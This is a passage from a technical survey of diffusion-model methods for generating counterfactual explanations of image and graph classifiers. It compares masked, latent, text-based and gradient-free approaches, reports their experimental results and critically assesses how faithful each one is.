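Sobieski and colleagues choose the region first and allow no change outside it. Their method, RCSB, uses an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a relative of the diffusion model that learns to fill a hole in a photograph instead of starting from pure noise. In the main experiments, RCSB starts with a mixture of 40 per cent original and 60 per cent noise in the region. In each of 100 steps, the network predicts the finished picture, and RCSB computes the classifier's gradient for that prediction and moves the region's contents along it. To keep the steps steady, RCSB averages the gradient over time and divides it by the length of the first gradient. Because the surroundings stay sharp throughout, the classifier gets more information than it would from an image that is noisy everywhere.

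The generator and the classifier were both trained on ImageNet. Sobieski and colleagues prefer this generator to Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about five billion images and might add features that were not in the classifier's training data.

RCSB finds a region automatically with integrated gradients, a saliency method that sums the classifier's gradients along a path of images leading to the photograph. Because the highest-scoring pixels are usually scattered, RCSB sums the scores within small square cells and keeps the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the image, such as 10 or 30 per cent. In a photograph of a squirrel, this selects the head. A segmentation program can also supply the region, or a user can paint it with a brush.

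The painted regions show that any of several changes can be enough to flip the same decision. The classifier labelled a cat a tiger when RCSB gave tiger colouring to only its paws or only its snout. In a picture of two cucumbers, turning one into a zucchini was enough to change the label.

Since all the pixels outside the region are the same as before, the new answer must be due to the pixels inside it. This is a firm conclusion that unconstrained methods cannot offer. But it does not follow that the region mattered to the original decision. Sobieski and colleagues also paired photographs with random regions covering 10 to 20 per cent of the image, which can be compared with saliency regions covering 20 per cent:

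| Pair | Flip rate, saliency region | Flip rate, random region | FID, saliency region | FID, random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 97.4% | 87.6% | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 99.9% | 96.6% | 23.4 | 9.0 |
| Egyptian cat and Persian cat | 100.0% | 96.9% | 31.3 | 12.4 |

Random regions work almost as well, so a successful edit shows that changing a region can flip the classifier's answer but is poor evidence that the classifier normally relies on that region. The random regions also have better FIDs, which Sobieski and colleagues attribute largely to RCSB leaving big parts of them unchanged. A low FID for a masked edit may therefore reflect how little new content the generator had to produce.

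The choice of saliency method also matters. Across 11 methods, the flip rate for zebras and sorrels ranged from 86.0 to 98.4 per cent and the FID from 7.5 to 15.2. The plain gradient had both the highest flip rate and the worst FID, possibly because it marks the pixels where a small change affects the score most, which helps an attack whether or not the result is readable.

Luu and colleagues use ScoreCAM, a saliency method that weights a network's internal feature maps by their influence on a class. Their method marks the pixels that matter most for the original class and edits only those, using Stable Diffusion. At every step, it sets the classifier's gradient g to zero outside the mask m. This cannot turn a helpful step into a harmful one, because

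g · (m ⊙ g) = ‖m ⊙ g‖²

is positive as long as some of the gradient remains (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). But the smaller the region, the less an equally long step achieves. In a test on 100 images, a saliency threshold of 0.5 flipped every answer, while a threshold of 0.7, which leaves a smaller region, flipped 95 per cent. The user has to set this threshold by hand, and each counterfactual takes about 150 seconds.

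One example turns a cougar cub into a cheetah by adding black stripes and spots to its face, leaving the grass and rocks unchanged. However, Stable Diffusion also receives the target class as a text prompt, so the spots may come from the prompt rather than the classifier. The mask prevents the prompt from changing the grass and rocks, but not the face.

### Masks that follow the gradient

The region that needs editing can change as the edit proceeds. Turning a closed mouth into a broad smile, for example, may require changing pixels on the cheeks that mattered little at first. MaskDiME, by Guo and colleagues, therefore recomputes its region at every step from the classifier's gradient on the current clean image. For "smile", it keeps the 5 per cent of pixels with the largest gradients, about 820 in a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, and widens the resulting mask slightly. Inside the mask it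 takes a guided step like DiME's, and elsewhere it inserts the original image with the same amount of noise.

A second, smaller mask applies to the clean image before the classifier receives it. On most datasets, this mask keeps the half of the first mask with the largest gradients and replaces the rest of the image with the original. Guo and colleagues added it because the classifier's gradient fades as the clean image approaches the target class, and the terms pulling the image back towards the original then outweigh it. Hiding part of the edit from the classifier keeps the gradient strong for longer.

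Their ablation on the CelebA smile task compares the kinds of mask, all with the same guidance strength except perhaps the fixed one, for which they do not list it:

| Mask | FID | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.94 | 5.71 | 100.0% |
| Fixed | 4.21 | 2.98 | 99.7% |
| Recomputed, same mask for both images | 0.71 | 2.66 | 100.0% |
| Recomputed, smaller mask for the clean image | 0.71 | 2.78 | 100.0% |

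Recomputing the mask clearly helps here. The smaller second mask improves none of these three scores, but it raises COUT from 0.81 to 0.87. COUT measures how quickly the classifier's answer changes as one copies the edit into the original, starting with the pixels that changed most.

On ImageNet, RCSB, which uses fixed regions, has a better FID than MaskDiME for zebras and sorrels (8.0 against 32.5), although MaskDiME flips more answers (99.7 against 94.7 per cent). The two methods use different generators, so these results do not isolate the effect of fixed or moving masks. But Guo and colleagues concede that gradients are noisy when there are many classes, and that their masks can then end up in the wrong place.

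### FiRe: editing at one noise level

MaskDiME still works through a descending series of noise levels. At high levels, the generator can make large changes, but they are hard to confine. As the noise decreases, changes become easier to confine, but the generator may no longer have enough freedom to create a smile. *FiRe* proposes staying at one intermediate level and editing the same noisy image repeatedly. It predicts the clean image in one step, using a type of generator called Pixel Mean Flow.

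The method starts by mixing the photograph and random noise with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The photograph therefore outweighs the noise, unlike in DiME. FiRe then repeats the following round up to 15 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the target score on the current clean image, averaged over 20 slightly disturbed copies. In the first round, the clean image is the photograph itself.
2. Keep the pixels with the largest gradients (5 per cent for "smile" on CelebA), discard all but the largest connected group, and widen it by two pixels.
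3. Add this region to the hard mask, which contains the regions from all rounds so far.
4. Compute a loss from the target class, the perceptual distance to the original and a small penalty on local artefacts. Trace its gradient back to the noisy image.
5. Change the noisy image along this gradient inside the hard mask, and reset it to its initial state everywhere else.
6. Predict a clean image from the result.
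7. Blend the prediction with the original photograph, using a soft mask made from the current region with its edges blurred.
8. Stop if the classifier gives the blended image a target probability of at least 0.85.

The hard mask keeps track of the regions edited in earlier rounds. Suppose the second round starts to lift a corner of the mouth, but the third round's gradient is strongest elsewhere. Without the hard mask, step 5 would erase the unfinished edit. The soft mask doesn't keep track of earlier edits, so the edit stays in the noisy image but does not appear in the picture until the classifier's gradient selects that corner again.

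The size of each change depends on the round k, counted from 0, and on the current target probability p. After a first step of 0.3η, where η is a fixed base size, it is

η · (k/14) · (0.85 − p)/0.85

or zero once p exceeds 0.85. Halfway through, at k = 7 and with p at 0.425, both factors are one half and the step is a quarter of η. Difficult faces thus get larger steps in later rounds, while faces close to the target get smaller ones.

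The ablation in *FiRe* adds these parts one at a time on the smile task of CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA. The split FID in the table compares counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs with the originals in the other half, so a method gains less by leaving its input photographs unchanged.

| Version | FID | Split FID | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
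| One guided step | 27.36 | 38.5 | 3.40 | 41.6% |
| Descending noise, 15 steps | 31.49 | 42.2 | 2.98 | 90.3% |
| Fixed noise, 15 steps | 19.13 | 30.2 | 2.95 | 95.2% |
| Fixed noise with a MaskDiME-style mask | 9.41 | 25.8 | 1.75 | 93.7% |
| Fixed noise with the hard and soft masks | 3.97 | 24.3 | 1.44 | 99.9% |
| The same with adaptive step sizes | 3.47 | 22.9 | 1.42 | 99.9% |
| Full method, with early stopping | 1.98 | 17.9 | 1.22 | 99.9% |

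Fixing the noise level lowers the FID by 12.4 points, and adding the hard and soft masks lowers it by another 15.2. The split FID falls by 12.0 points with the fixed noise and by only another 5.9 with the masks, so much of the masks' apparent gain in realism comes from untouched pixels. The table doesn't show that descending noise is a bad idea, because the descending version it tests has no mask. MaskDiME, which has both masks and a descending schedule, reaches an FID of 2.51 on the same task.

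Early stopping improves FiRe's FID from 3.47 to 1.98, whereas a similar rule made DiME's pictures worse. This may be because DiME still has to remove the remaining noise after the guidance stops, and the generator keeps redrawing the picture during that process. Each round of FiRe ends with a clean picture, so stopping also ends the redrawing. FiRe also stops only once the probability reaches 0.85, while DiME's variant stopped as soon as the classifier's prediction changed. Early stopping slightly worsens FiRe's COUT, from 0.66 to 0.62.

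The method is sensitive to the noise level:

| Weight of the noise | FID | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.37 | 3.16 | 87.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.98 | 1.22 | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 8.14 | 1.78 | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 12.6 | 2.20 | 99.9% |

Too little noise prevents some faces from changing enough to flip the answer, while too much makes the generator redraw more than necessary, even inside the masks. Oddly, the lowest noise level changes the most attributes, perhaps because the search runs for more rounds there and accumulates side effects. The other tasks also used the 0.4 setting, but the sensitivity test covers only this task.

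FiRe takes 6.37 minutes to generate 1,000 counterfactuals, about a third of MaskDiME's time, and uses an eighth of the arithmetic operations. This was measured on the smaller CelebA pictures and excludes training the clean-image predictor, which took 20.4 hours on four graphics cards for that dataset, while MaskDiME can reuse a published diffusion model. If FiRe saves about 13 minutes per 1,000 pictures, it has to generate nearly 100,000 to make up for the training time. The difference would be smaller for a hospital with its own X-ray collection, since it might have to train a generator for either method.

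### What a mask can hide

A mask limits where the generator may draw, but inside the masked region it is still hard to tell which changes come from the generator and which from the classifier. The mask can also select the wrong region. In the two-feature example with the score x₁ + 10 · x₂, suppose the faint texture x₂ lies on the wall behind the person. A mask that keeps the largest gradients then selects the wall, although the mouth accounts for most of the difference in score between real photographs. Averaging the gradient over perturbed copies, as FiRe does, reduces random noise in the mask but would not correct this error.

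Guo and colleagues and *FiRe* both present the match between their edits and the region the classifier responds to as a strength. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the masks come from the same kind of gradient as the saliency maps used for comparison. An edit confined to the most sensitive pixels will match a map of the most sensitive pixels whether or not those pixels explain the decision.

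A fixed region can exclude the real cause of a classifier's decision. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag, but a radiologist allows changes only to the lungs. Random regions were so often sufficient on ImageNet that the search may well succeed here too, and the radiologist would see a believable change in the lungs and no sign of the tag's influence. Saliency for the original class can also miss the tag. If adding a tag would flip the answer, the empty corner where it belongs may have no importance for the current label. FiRe can miss the tag because it keeps only the largest connected group of pixels in each round and may discard a small one in the corner. Repeating the search with changes allowed only outside the lungs would at least give the tag a chance to appear.

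## Editing through latent codes, words and concepts, and without gradients

A mask limits which pixels an edit may change. Editing the inputs that a generator turns into pixels, such as a text prompt or a short code, instead limits the kinds of change. Several of these methods also work without the classifier's gradient, which is useful when the classifier runs as an online service that returns only scores or labels. But the less information a method gets from the classifier about each image, the more of the edit has to come from elsewhere, usually the generator.

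### Optimising the inputs of a text-to-image model

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) still uses the gradient, but applies it to the inputs of Stable Diffusion instead of the image. Its sampler adds no fresh noise, so three inputs determine the final image: the starting noise, the encoding of the text prompt, and the encoding of the empty prompt that classifier-free guidance uses for comparison. The two encodings can differ from one denoising step to the next. DiG-IN generates an image, computes a loss on it, backpropagates through every denoising step, and adjusts all three inputs.

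To make a counterfactual, it proceeds as follows:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph, for example as a dog at the beach.
2. An inversion procedure finds inputs with which Stable Diffusion closely reproduces the photograph.
3. DiG-IN replaces the original class name in the caption with the target class, so that the prompt now asks for a cat at the beach. To preserve the layout, it reuses the generator's attention maps, which record where in the picture each word has its effect.
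4. It optimises the inputs to raise log p(y′ | x′) − d(x′, x). Here d counts only differences outside the main object, which a segmentation program outlines.

The first three steps don't use the classifier, yet Augustin and colleagues find that they often produce a good starting point. However, the classifier's confidence in the target class is often still low after these steps, and the picture has changed more than it needs to. The fourth step corrects both problems by using the classifier's gradient to adjust the cat that the generator has already produced. Seeing what the classifier contributed would therefore require comparing the final picture with the one from step 3, not with the photograph.

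In a user study on randomly selected ImageNet edits, participants rated 76.0 per cent of DiG-IN's pictures realistic, compared with 40.4 per cent of DVCE's. They saw meaningful features of the target class in 81.3 and 63.7 per cent, respectively. They judged DiG-IN's picture better in 59.5 per cent of cases and DVCE's in 18.1 per cent, and rated the rest equal. DiG-IN needs neither a robust classifier nor a generator trained on the classifier's own dataset, and it also worked for classifiers of cars, birds and dishes. But the quality of its pictures comes mostly from Stable Diffusion, so the ratings are little evidence of whether the edits follow the classifier.

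The penalty on background changes, like a region fixed in advance, can hide a classifier's reliance on the background. To look for such reliance, Augustin and colleagues reverse the penalty, so that it protects the object and leaves the background free to change. They then edit the image to raise or lower the activity of a single neuron in the last layer of a ResNet-50. For one photograph of a fiddler crab, raising the activity added sand and increased the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" from 0.93 to 0.99. Lowering it removed the sand and reduced the confidence to 0.04, although the crab barely changed. This is better evidence about the classifier than the cat example, because the generator was given no target class to illustrate.

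### Images that divide two classifiers

DiG-IN can also look for pictures on which two classifiers f and g disagree. It starts from random noise and a prompt with the class name, and maximises

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

The subtraction matters for attribution because Stable Diffusion's usual way of drawing the class raises both classifiers' probabilities and so does not increase the difference between them. The search therefore has to find features that only one classifier responds to.

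In one experiment, f was a robust vision transformer and g was an ordinary one. The pictures kept the objects' shapes but lost their texture, so they looked like smooth cartoons. For one picture of a head of cabbage, the robust classifier's confidence rose from 0.57 to 0.82, while the ordinary classifier's fell from 0.95 to zero. This agrees with earlier findings that robust classifiers rely more on shape.

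A second experiment compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name. The search showed that CLIP labels waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs of such scenes online, and CLIP made the same mistakes. It gave two photographs of waffles a probability of 1.00 for "waffle iron", while the ImageNet classifier gave them 0.18 and 0.02. The bridge error also occurs in ImageNet's test photographs, where CLIP labels 14 per cent of the viaducts as steel arch bridges. Counterfactuals that corrected this label changed the shape of the arch.

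The generated pictures here suggested a hypothesis, which real photographs then confirmed. The search can find only what Stable Diffusion can draw, but the confirmed errors don't depend on the generator.

### Gradients estimated from the classifier's scores

FreeMCG, the method by which Kim and colleagues stretch a classifier's gradient along the data manifold, needs only the classifier's scores. One can estimate the product of covariance and gradient without computing the gradient itself. Let x_k be K realistic neighbours of the image, with mean x̄, and let f̄ be their mean score. Then

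(1/K) · Σ (x_k − x̄) · (f(x_k) − f̄) ≈ Cov(x) · ∇f

The left side can be computed from only the neighbours and their scores. In the two-feature example with the score x₁ + 10 · x₂ and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the covariance of the score with x₁ is 1, and with x₂ it is 10 · 0.0001, or 0.001. The estimate therefore points along (1, 0.001), which is also the direction of the smallest change measured in units of the data's spread. It is less accurate when the score is strongly curved, and its error grows as the cube of the neighbours' distance from their mean.

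To make a counterfactual, Kim and colleagues create 100 noisy copies of the photograph, starting at step 400 of 1,000, and denoise them together. At each step they estimate the clean image for every copy, run the classifier on these estimates, and push all copies towards those that score well. A copy's score is a weighted combination of the classifier's scores for all the classes. If the classifier currently gives the original class 0.7, the target 0.1 and two other classes 0.1 each, the weights are −0.7 for the original class, 0.9 for the target and −0.1 for each of the others. A further term pulls the copies back towards the photograph, and the average of the 100 finished copies is the counterfactual.

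The diffusion model receives no class label or prompt, so its only information about the target class comes from the classifier's scores. Kim and colleagues point out that the text prompts in LDCE can introduce the generator's biases. The generator limits FreeMCG differently, because each push is a weighted sum of the differences among 100 copies. The push can therefore use at most 99 directions in a space of 196,608 pixel values, and the generator determines which ones. If none of the copies of an X-ray gains or loses a hospital tag, the estimate for that step cannot show that the tag matters.

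Kim and colleagues tested FreeMCG on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. DVCE ran without its cone projection, and the last three columns give average ratings from a user study:

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Visible change | Similarity to original | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 85.8% | 71.38 | 2.38 | 3.26 | 2.77 |
| LDCE | 61.7% | 63.04 | 2.59 | 2.87 | 2.59 |
| FreeMCG | 51.5% | 66.89 | 3.74 | 3.52 | 3.13 |

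Nearly half of FreeMCG's pictures are not valid counterfactuals. Kim and colleagues argue that many of them are informative anyway, and that the other methods often flip the answer without meaningfully changing the picture. Adversarial examples do score well on flip rate, but a picture that looks like a tiger to a person and not to the classifier does not show what would have changed the classifier's answer. The ratings may also be somewhat generous, because Kim and colleagues tried two strengths for the pull towards the photograph and kept the more informative picture.

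On chest X-rays, Kim and colleagues replaced the joint denoising with repeated small steps along the estimated gradient. When they edited diseased scans to look healthy, the classifier's answer flipped in 99.2 per cent of cases, compared with 97.9 per cent for DVCE, but the FID was worse (42.54 against 23.57). In a scan with an enlarged heart, the edit shrank the heart and made the ribs clearer. The researchers conclude that the classifier has learned a spurious link between visible ribs and a normal heart. However, they had trained the diffusion model on the same collection of X-rays, so it could have learned that link as well.

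### Directions that work on many images

FreeMCG queries the classifier at every step of every edit. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) instead learn from variations of a single photograph and apply the result to a whole dataset. They use a diffusion autoencoder, a diffusion model with an encoder that compresses an image into a short code, typically 512 numbers. The denoising network receives this code at every step. A second code, as large as the image, is the starting noise from which the sampler can rebuild the photograph accurately.

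Their procedure has five steps:

1. Encode one source photograph.
2. Shift its short code by many small random amounts, decode the results, and record the classifier's score for each picture and its LPIPS distance from the original.
3. Train a small network to predict these two numbers from the code.
4. Compute this network's gradient at the source code, for a weighted sum of the two numbers. The result is the global direction.
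5. For any other photograph, shift its short code along this direction by various amounts and keep the picture with the best combination of score and distance.

The classifier provides scores in steps 2 and 5. The autoencoder has a large influence because it determines what a shift of the code looks like. On CelebA-HQ, one direction flipped the classifier's "smile" prediction for 97.5 per cent of the faces, and another flipped its "age" prediction for 96.0 per cent. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the rates ranged from 74.7 per cent for lung lesions to 91.4 per cent for lung opacity. These results suggest that the autoencoder's codes contain something like a general direction for age. Any good age classifier would probably respond to it, but need not use everything that changes along it.

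The choice of source photograph has little effect on the scores. With five sources for "age", the flip rate averaged 96.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But the pictures differed, because each direction altered the skin, eyes and chin differently. A single direction also affected faces differently, altering a woman's skin and mouth but mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek attribute the lip changes to the moustaches of older men in the data. Further directions come from the second derivatives of the small network. They are at right angles to one another in code space, and the best of them for "smile" flipped 91.4 per cent of the answers.

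The short code also leaves out small details, such as earrings and single strands of hair. Sobieski and Biecek keep the starting noise fixed because it affects only these details, so their method could easily miss a smile classifier's reliance on earrings.

To separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones, they compute an attribution map from a series of pictures x¹ to xᵐ along the direction. Pixel i receives the value

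((x¹_i − xᵐ_i)/(m − 1)) · Σ (f(xᵏ⁺¹) − f(xᵏ)) / (xᵏ⁺¹_i − xᵏ_i)

In the example, the edit changes the mouth, eyes, nose and hair clip, and the map highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose. The formula behind the map divides the change in score by the change in one pixel, although all the pixels changed at once. If a pixel changes by equal amounts from one picture to the next, the pixel differences cancel, and its value on the map is the whole change in score, f(x¹) − f(xᵐ), whether it lies on the teeth or on the hair clip. Differences in value among the changing pixels therefore depend on how unevenly they change along the series, which is only loosely related to what the classifier uses.

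Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, do the search by formula. Their method, DiDAE, uses a large pretrained network such as CLIP as a fixed encoder and trains only the diffusion decoder. They divide the code space into perpendicular directions v_k, which they obtain either from attribute labels or from the directions in which the codes vary most. To explain a classifier, they first fit a linear score w · z that imitates its answers from the code z. For each direction, they then reverse the sign of this score by adding

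δ = −2 · ((w · z)/(w · v_k)) · v_k

Suppose the score is 1.5. For a direction with w · v_k = 0.5, the formula moves the code by 6 units and the score becomes −1.5. For a direction with w · v_k = 0.01, it moves the code by 300 units to reach the same score. Every direction with nonzero w · v_k therefore yields a counterfactual, even if the imitation barely depends on it, but the codes for such weak directions may lie far from those of real images. The step size is therefore as informative as the picture, because a short step means that the imitation depends strongly on that direction.

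In their main test on faces, Bender and Morik trained a ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair on pictures in which hair colour and gender coincided 98 per cent of the time. As in the squares test of SCE, they counted a flip only if a newly trained copy of the classifier repeated it. By this measure, DiDAE succeeded in 42.0 per cent of cases, ACE in 26.5 and SCE in 92.0. But DiDAE is much faster than SCE, producing about 12 pictures a second, while SCE takes about 50 seconds to produce one.

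DiDAE's rate was only 49.0 per cent even for a linear classifier that works directly on CLIP's codes. No imitation is necessary there, and the formula reverses the score exactly, so most of the failures must arise when the decoder turns the code into a picture, unless the newly trained copy was at fault. Bender and Morik suggest that DiDAE is weaker than SCE probably because the inversion loses detail and some edited codes lie outside the range the decoder can handle.

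Because DiDAE is fast, they use it to repair classifiers. When an edit changes the classifier's answer but not the feature that defines the class, they add the edited picture to the training data with its original label and retrain. On the artificial images of squares, this raised the ResNet's accuracy, averaged over all combinations of label and shortcut, from 51.1 to 91.9 per cent. For blond hair, it rose only from 74.3 to 78.3 per cent.

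### Words learned from predicted labels

An online classifier may return only a label. In *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2024) show that labels alone are enough to produce counterfactuals. Their method, TIME, learns new "words" for Stable Diffusion while keeping the model's weights fixed. Each "word" is a list of numbers used in a prompt in place of an ordinary word's encoding.

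Take again the photograph of the smiling woman, now at 256 by 256 pixels. Before TIME can edit it, it needs some preparation, which it does once for the whole dataset:

1. It learns a context word from all the training photographs, without labels. It puts the word into a short prompt, adds noise to a photograph, and adjusts the word so that the generator predicts the noise better. After 800 rounds, the word represents what the photographs have in common, such as a face in the centre.
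2. The classifier labels all the training photographs. From those it calls "smiling", TIME learns a word in the same way, with the context word already in the prompt. It learns another from those the classifier calls "not smiling".

(In practice, each "word" consists of three such lists of numbers.) The edit itself then takes four steps:

3. The classifier labels the woman's photograph "smiling". Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses the photograph into a small grid of codes.
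4. TIME runs the denoising backwards for 25 of 50 steps, with the word for "smiling" in the prompt. This gives a noisy grid from which the same prompt would restore the original grid.
5. It exchanges the two class words and runs the 25 steps forwards again. The result is a woman with closed lips, if all goes well.
6. The classifier labels the new picture. If it still says "smiling", TIME repeats steps 4 and 5 with more noise and stronger guidance, up to three times.

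Step 4 has to be exact, or the picture would change even if no words were swapped. Ordinary inversion is only approximate, because undoing a denoising step requires the network's prediction for the noisier image, which is not yet available. TIME uses EDICT, which keeps two copies of the grid, x and y. Each step updates x with the noise predicted from y, then updates y with the noise predicted from the new x. To reverse the step, EDICT recomputes the second prediction from the new x and recovers the old y, then recomputes the first prediction from the old y and recovers the old x. EDICT also mixes the two copies to keep them close together, and simple algebra can undo this mixing.

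The guidance in step 5 replaces the usual comparison with an empty prompt by a comparison with the original class:

(1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, target word) − w · ε_θ(x_t, original word)

With w = 3, TIME's first setting, this is four times the prediction for "not smiling" minus three times the prediction for "smiling". It pushes the face towards one group of photographs and away from the other. In an ablation with w = 4 and 35 steps, this raised the flip rate from 75.9 to 92.9 per cent. Removing the context word lowered the rate to 73.9 per cent. In a similar test, the first setting flipped only 30.1 per cent of the answers, so most faces probably need at least one repeat.

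Partial noising in DiME redraws much of the face even without guidance, whereas in TIME nearly every difference comes from swapping words. But it is less clear what the words mean, because the word for "smiling" describes whatever the photographs in that group share. If smiling people in the collection often wear lipstick, the word may include lipstick, whether or not the classifier uses it.

The classifier influences the words only through the labels it gives the photographs. Suppose one classifier relies on the mouth and another on the cheeks, but they agree on the label of every training photograph. TIME would then learn the same words for both and make the same first attempt at editing the woman's photograph. The results could differ only after the check in step 6. A user can therefore take the result as showing how the two groups differ, confirmed by a changed label, but cannot conclude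 that the visible differences caused the classifier's decision.

On CelebA-HQ, TIME and the global directions compare as follows with two methods that use the gradient:

| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: attributes changed | Smile: flip rate | Age: FID | Age: attributes changed | Age: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 2.63 | 97.0% | 18.7 | 2.10 | 97.0% |
| ACE | 3.21 | 1.56 | 95.0% | 5.31 | 1.53 | 95.0% |
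| TIME | 10.98 | 2.97 | 97.1% | 20.9 | 4.19 | 89.9% |
| Global directions | 7.26 | 2.84 | 97.5% | 9.47 | 4.51 | 96.0% |

Both methods without gradients flip about as many answers as the others, except TIME for "age". But they change more attributes, and for "age" more than twice as many as ACE. One would expect this if they edit a whole concept and everything that usually accompanies it, instead of the particular features the classifier responds to. A face-recognition network matched only 79.3 per cent of TIME's "age" pictures to the original person, compared with 99.6 per cent for ACE. On an older graphics card, TIME takes at most 45 seconds per edit, compared with 62 for ACE and 163 for DiME. But TIME needs the classifier's training photographs, which the global directions do not.

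TIME does much worse on street scenes, where a classifier decides whether a car should stop or drive on. It flipped 81.8 per cent of the classifier's answers, with an FID of 51.5, while ACE flipped 99.9 per cent, with an FID of 1.02. Jeanneret and colleagues report that TIME changes most of the scene, but they still find some of the pictures useful, such as those where red lights disappear as the answer changes from "stop" to "drive on". Because so much else changes too, a user would need another test to know that the lights were responsible.

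### Concepts built into the generator

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) puts a classifier inside the generator. Its method, C-VCE, gives the denoising network a concept bottleneck, a layer in which each number stands for a named attribute, such as "smiling" or "young". The first half of the network predicts the attributes from the noisy image, and the second half uses them to predict the noise. The network learns both tasks together, using CelebA's attribute labels.

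To edit a face, a user overwrites an attribute, for example by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1. C-VCE adds noise to the image's codes up to step 200 and denoises them with the changed attribute. At each step it also computes a mask M from a classifier's gradient, and combines two noise predictions:

M · ε_concept + (1 − M) · (x_t − √ᾱ_t · x)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)

Here x is the original encoded in the generator's latent codes. By the mixing formula, the fraction on the right is exactly the noise that separates x_t from x, so denoising leads back to the original outside the mask. The changed attribute determines what appears inside the mask.

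Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a version of DVCE that works on the same kind of codes. For CelebA, with "smiling" as the attribute in their example pictures, the results were:

| Method | Flip rate | Mean pixel difference | Split FID | Pictures in which a face detector fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE on codes | 99.84% | 0.0227 | 11.65 | 3.84% |
| C-VCE | 97.88% | 0.0156 | 11.42 | 2.44% |

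C-VCE stays closer to the original, and its smiles lack the glowing teeth that the other method sometimes produces. But its edits explain very little about an independently trained classifier. Oueslati and colleagues use an outside classifier to measure the flip rate after the edit. It may also supply the gradient for the mask, since their overview of the method mentions an external classifier there, although they otherwise describe the classifier as part of the generator. If it does, it influences where the face changes. It has no influence on what appears there, because the generator learned what "smiling" means from CelebA's labels.

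The user overwrites the built-in classifier's prediction, so even that classifier does not determine the edit. The edited image shows how the generator renders an attribute, which helps people inspect or control the generator. A flipped label from an outside classifier shows that the classifier responds to a typical smile, but not which part of the smile it responds to.

Oueslati and colleagues asked C-VCE and a version of DVCE to add beards to women, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. The version of DVCE drew beards, often with visible artefacts, and flipped 74.83 per cent of the classifier's answers. C-VCE left the faces almost unchanged and flipped 1.27 per cent. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as a strength of C-VCE, because the result respects the correlations in the data. Someone investigating the classifier could see it as a weakness, because the unrealistic pictures show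 that the classifier reports a beard on a woman's face when something like one is there, and C-VCE conceals this.

When "female" was changed to "male", C-VCE removed the make-up but kept the long hair, since some men in CelebA have long hair. The C-VCE paper states that correlations in the training data determine such edits. C-VCE would therefore produce much the same picture for a different classifier, except perhaps for the mask. One could instead train the concept layer on a classifier's predicted labels, as TIME does with its words, but two classifiers that predict the same labels would still get the same concepts.

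## Graphs, tables, medical scans and predicted numbers

The methods described so far make small changes to pixels or codes until the classifier's prediction switches to another class. But an atom's element is discrete, so it cannot change by a small amount, and a model that estimates a person's age predicts a number, so it has no class to switch to. Such inputs and outputs require a different form of noise, guidance or target, which also affects how much of an edit comes from the model being explained.

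### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and both have types, such as carbon or nitrogen and single or double. Gaussian noise would turn these types into fractions and join every atom weakly to every other. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, therefore use a diffusion model whose noise replaces types at random. For each step t, a matrix Q_t lists the probability that one type turns into another. After t steps, the probabilities for an atom are

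x_0 · Q_1 · Q_2 · … · Q_t

where x_0 is a row of zeros with a single 1 for the atom's original type. "No bond" counts as a bond type, so the same kind of noise adds and removes edges. The denoising network receives the noisy graph and predicts the original type of every atom and every bond.

Their method, GDCE-I, does not use the classifier's gradient, because a heavily noised graph is no longer a molecule and has no meaningful toxicity to predict. Instead, the classifier labels the training graphs, and the diffusion model learns to generate graphs with a given label, much as TIME learns its words. To edit a molecule, GDCE-I proceeds as follows:

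1. Add noise to the molecule step by step and store every state.
2. Go back through the stored states. At each step, record random numbers with which the network, given the original label, reproduces the next state exactly.
3. Change the label to the target class and denoise again from a lightly noised state, reusing the recorded numbers.
4. If the classifier's answer stays the same, repeat step 3 from a noisier state.

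The random numbers come from a standard way of drawing a type. One adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each type's probability and picks the type with the largest sum. Take a molecule with a benzene ring, which consists of six carbon atoms, and a classifier that detects such rings. With made-up probabilities, one denoising step for one of the carbons might look like this:

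| Type | Recorded number | Probability, label "benzene ring" | Sum | Probability, label "no benzene ring" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.31 |
| Nitrogen | 1.05 | 0.08 | −1.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Oxygen | 0.28 | 0.02 | −3.63 | 0.05 | −2.72 |

With the original label, carbon has the largest sum, so the atom stays carbon. With the new label, nitrogen has the largest sum. If this also holds in the later steps, the ring becomes pyridine, which has five carbons and a nitrogen. A smaller shift, to 0.70 for carbon and 0.25 for nitrogen, would have left the carbon in place. With the recorded numbers, atoms whose probabilities barely change therefore stay the same. The recorded numbers can also determine which atom changes. The six carbons of a plain benzene ring are chemically identical, so which of them becomes nitrogen depends on chance and not on the classifier.

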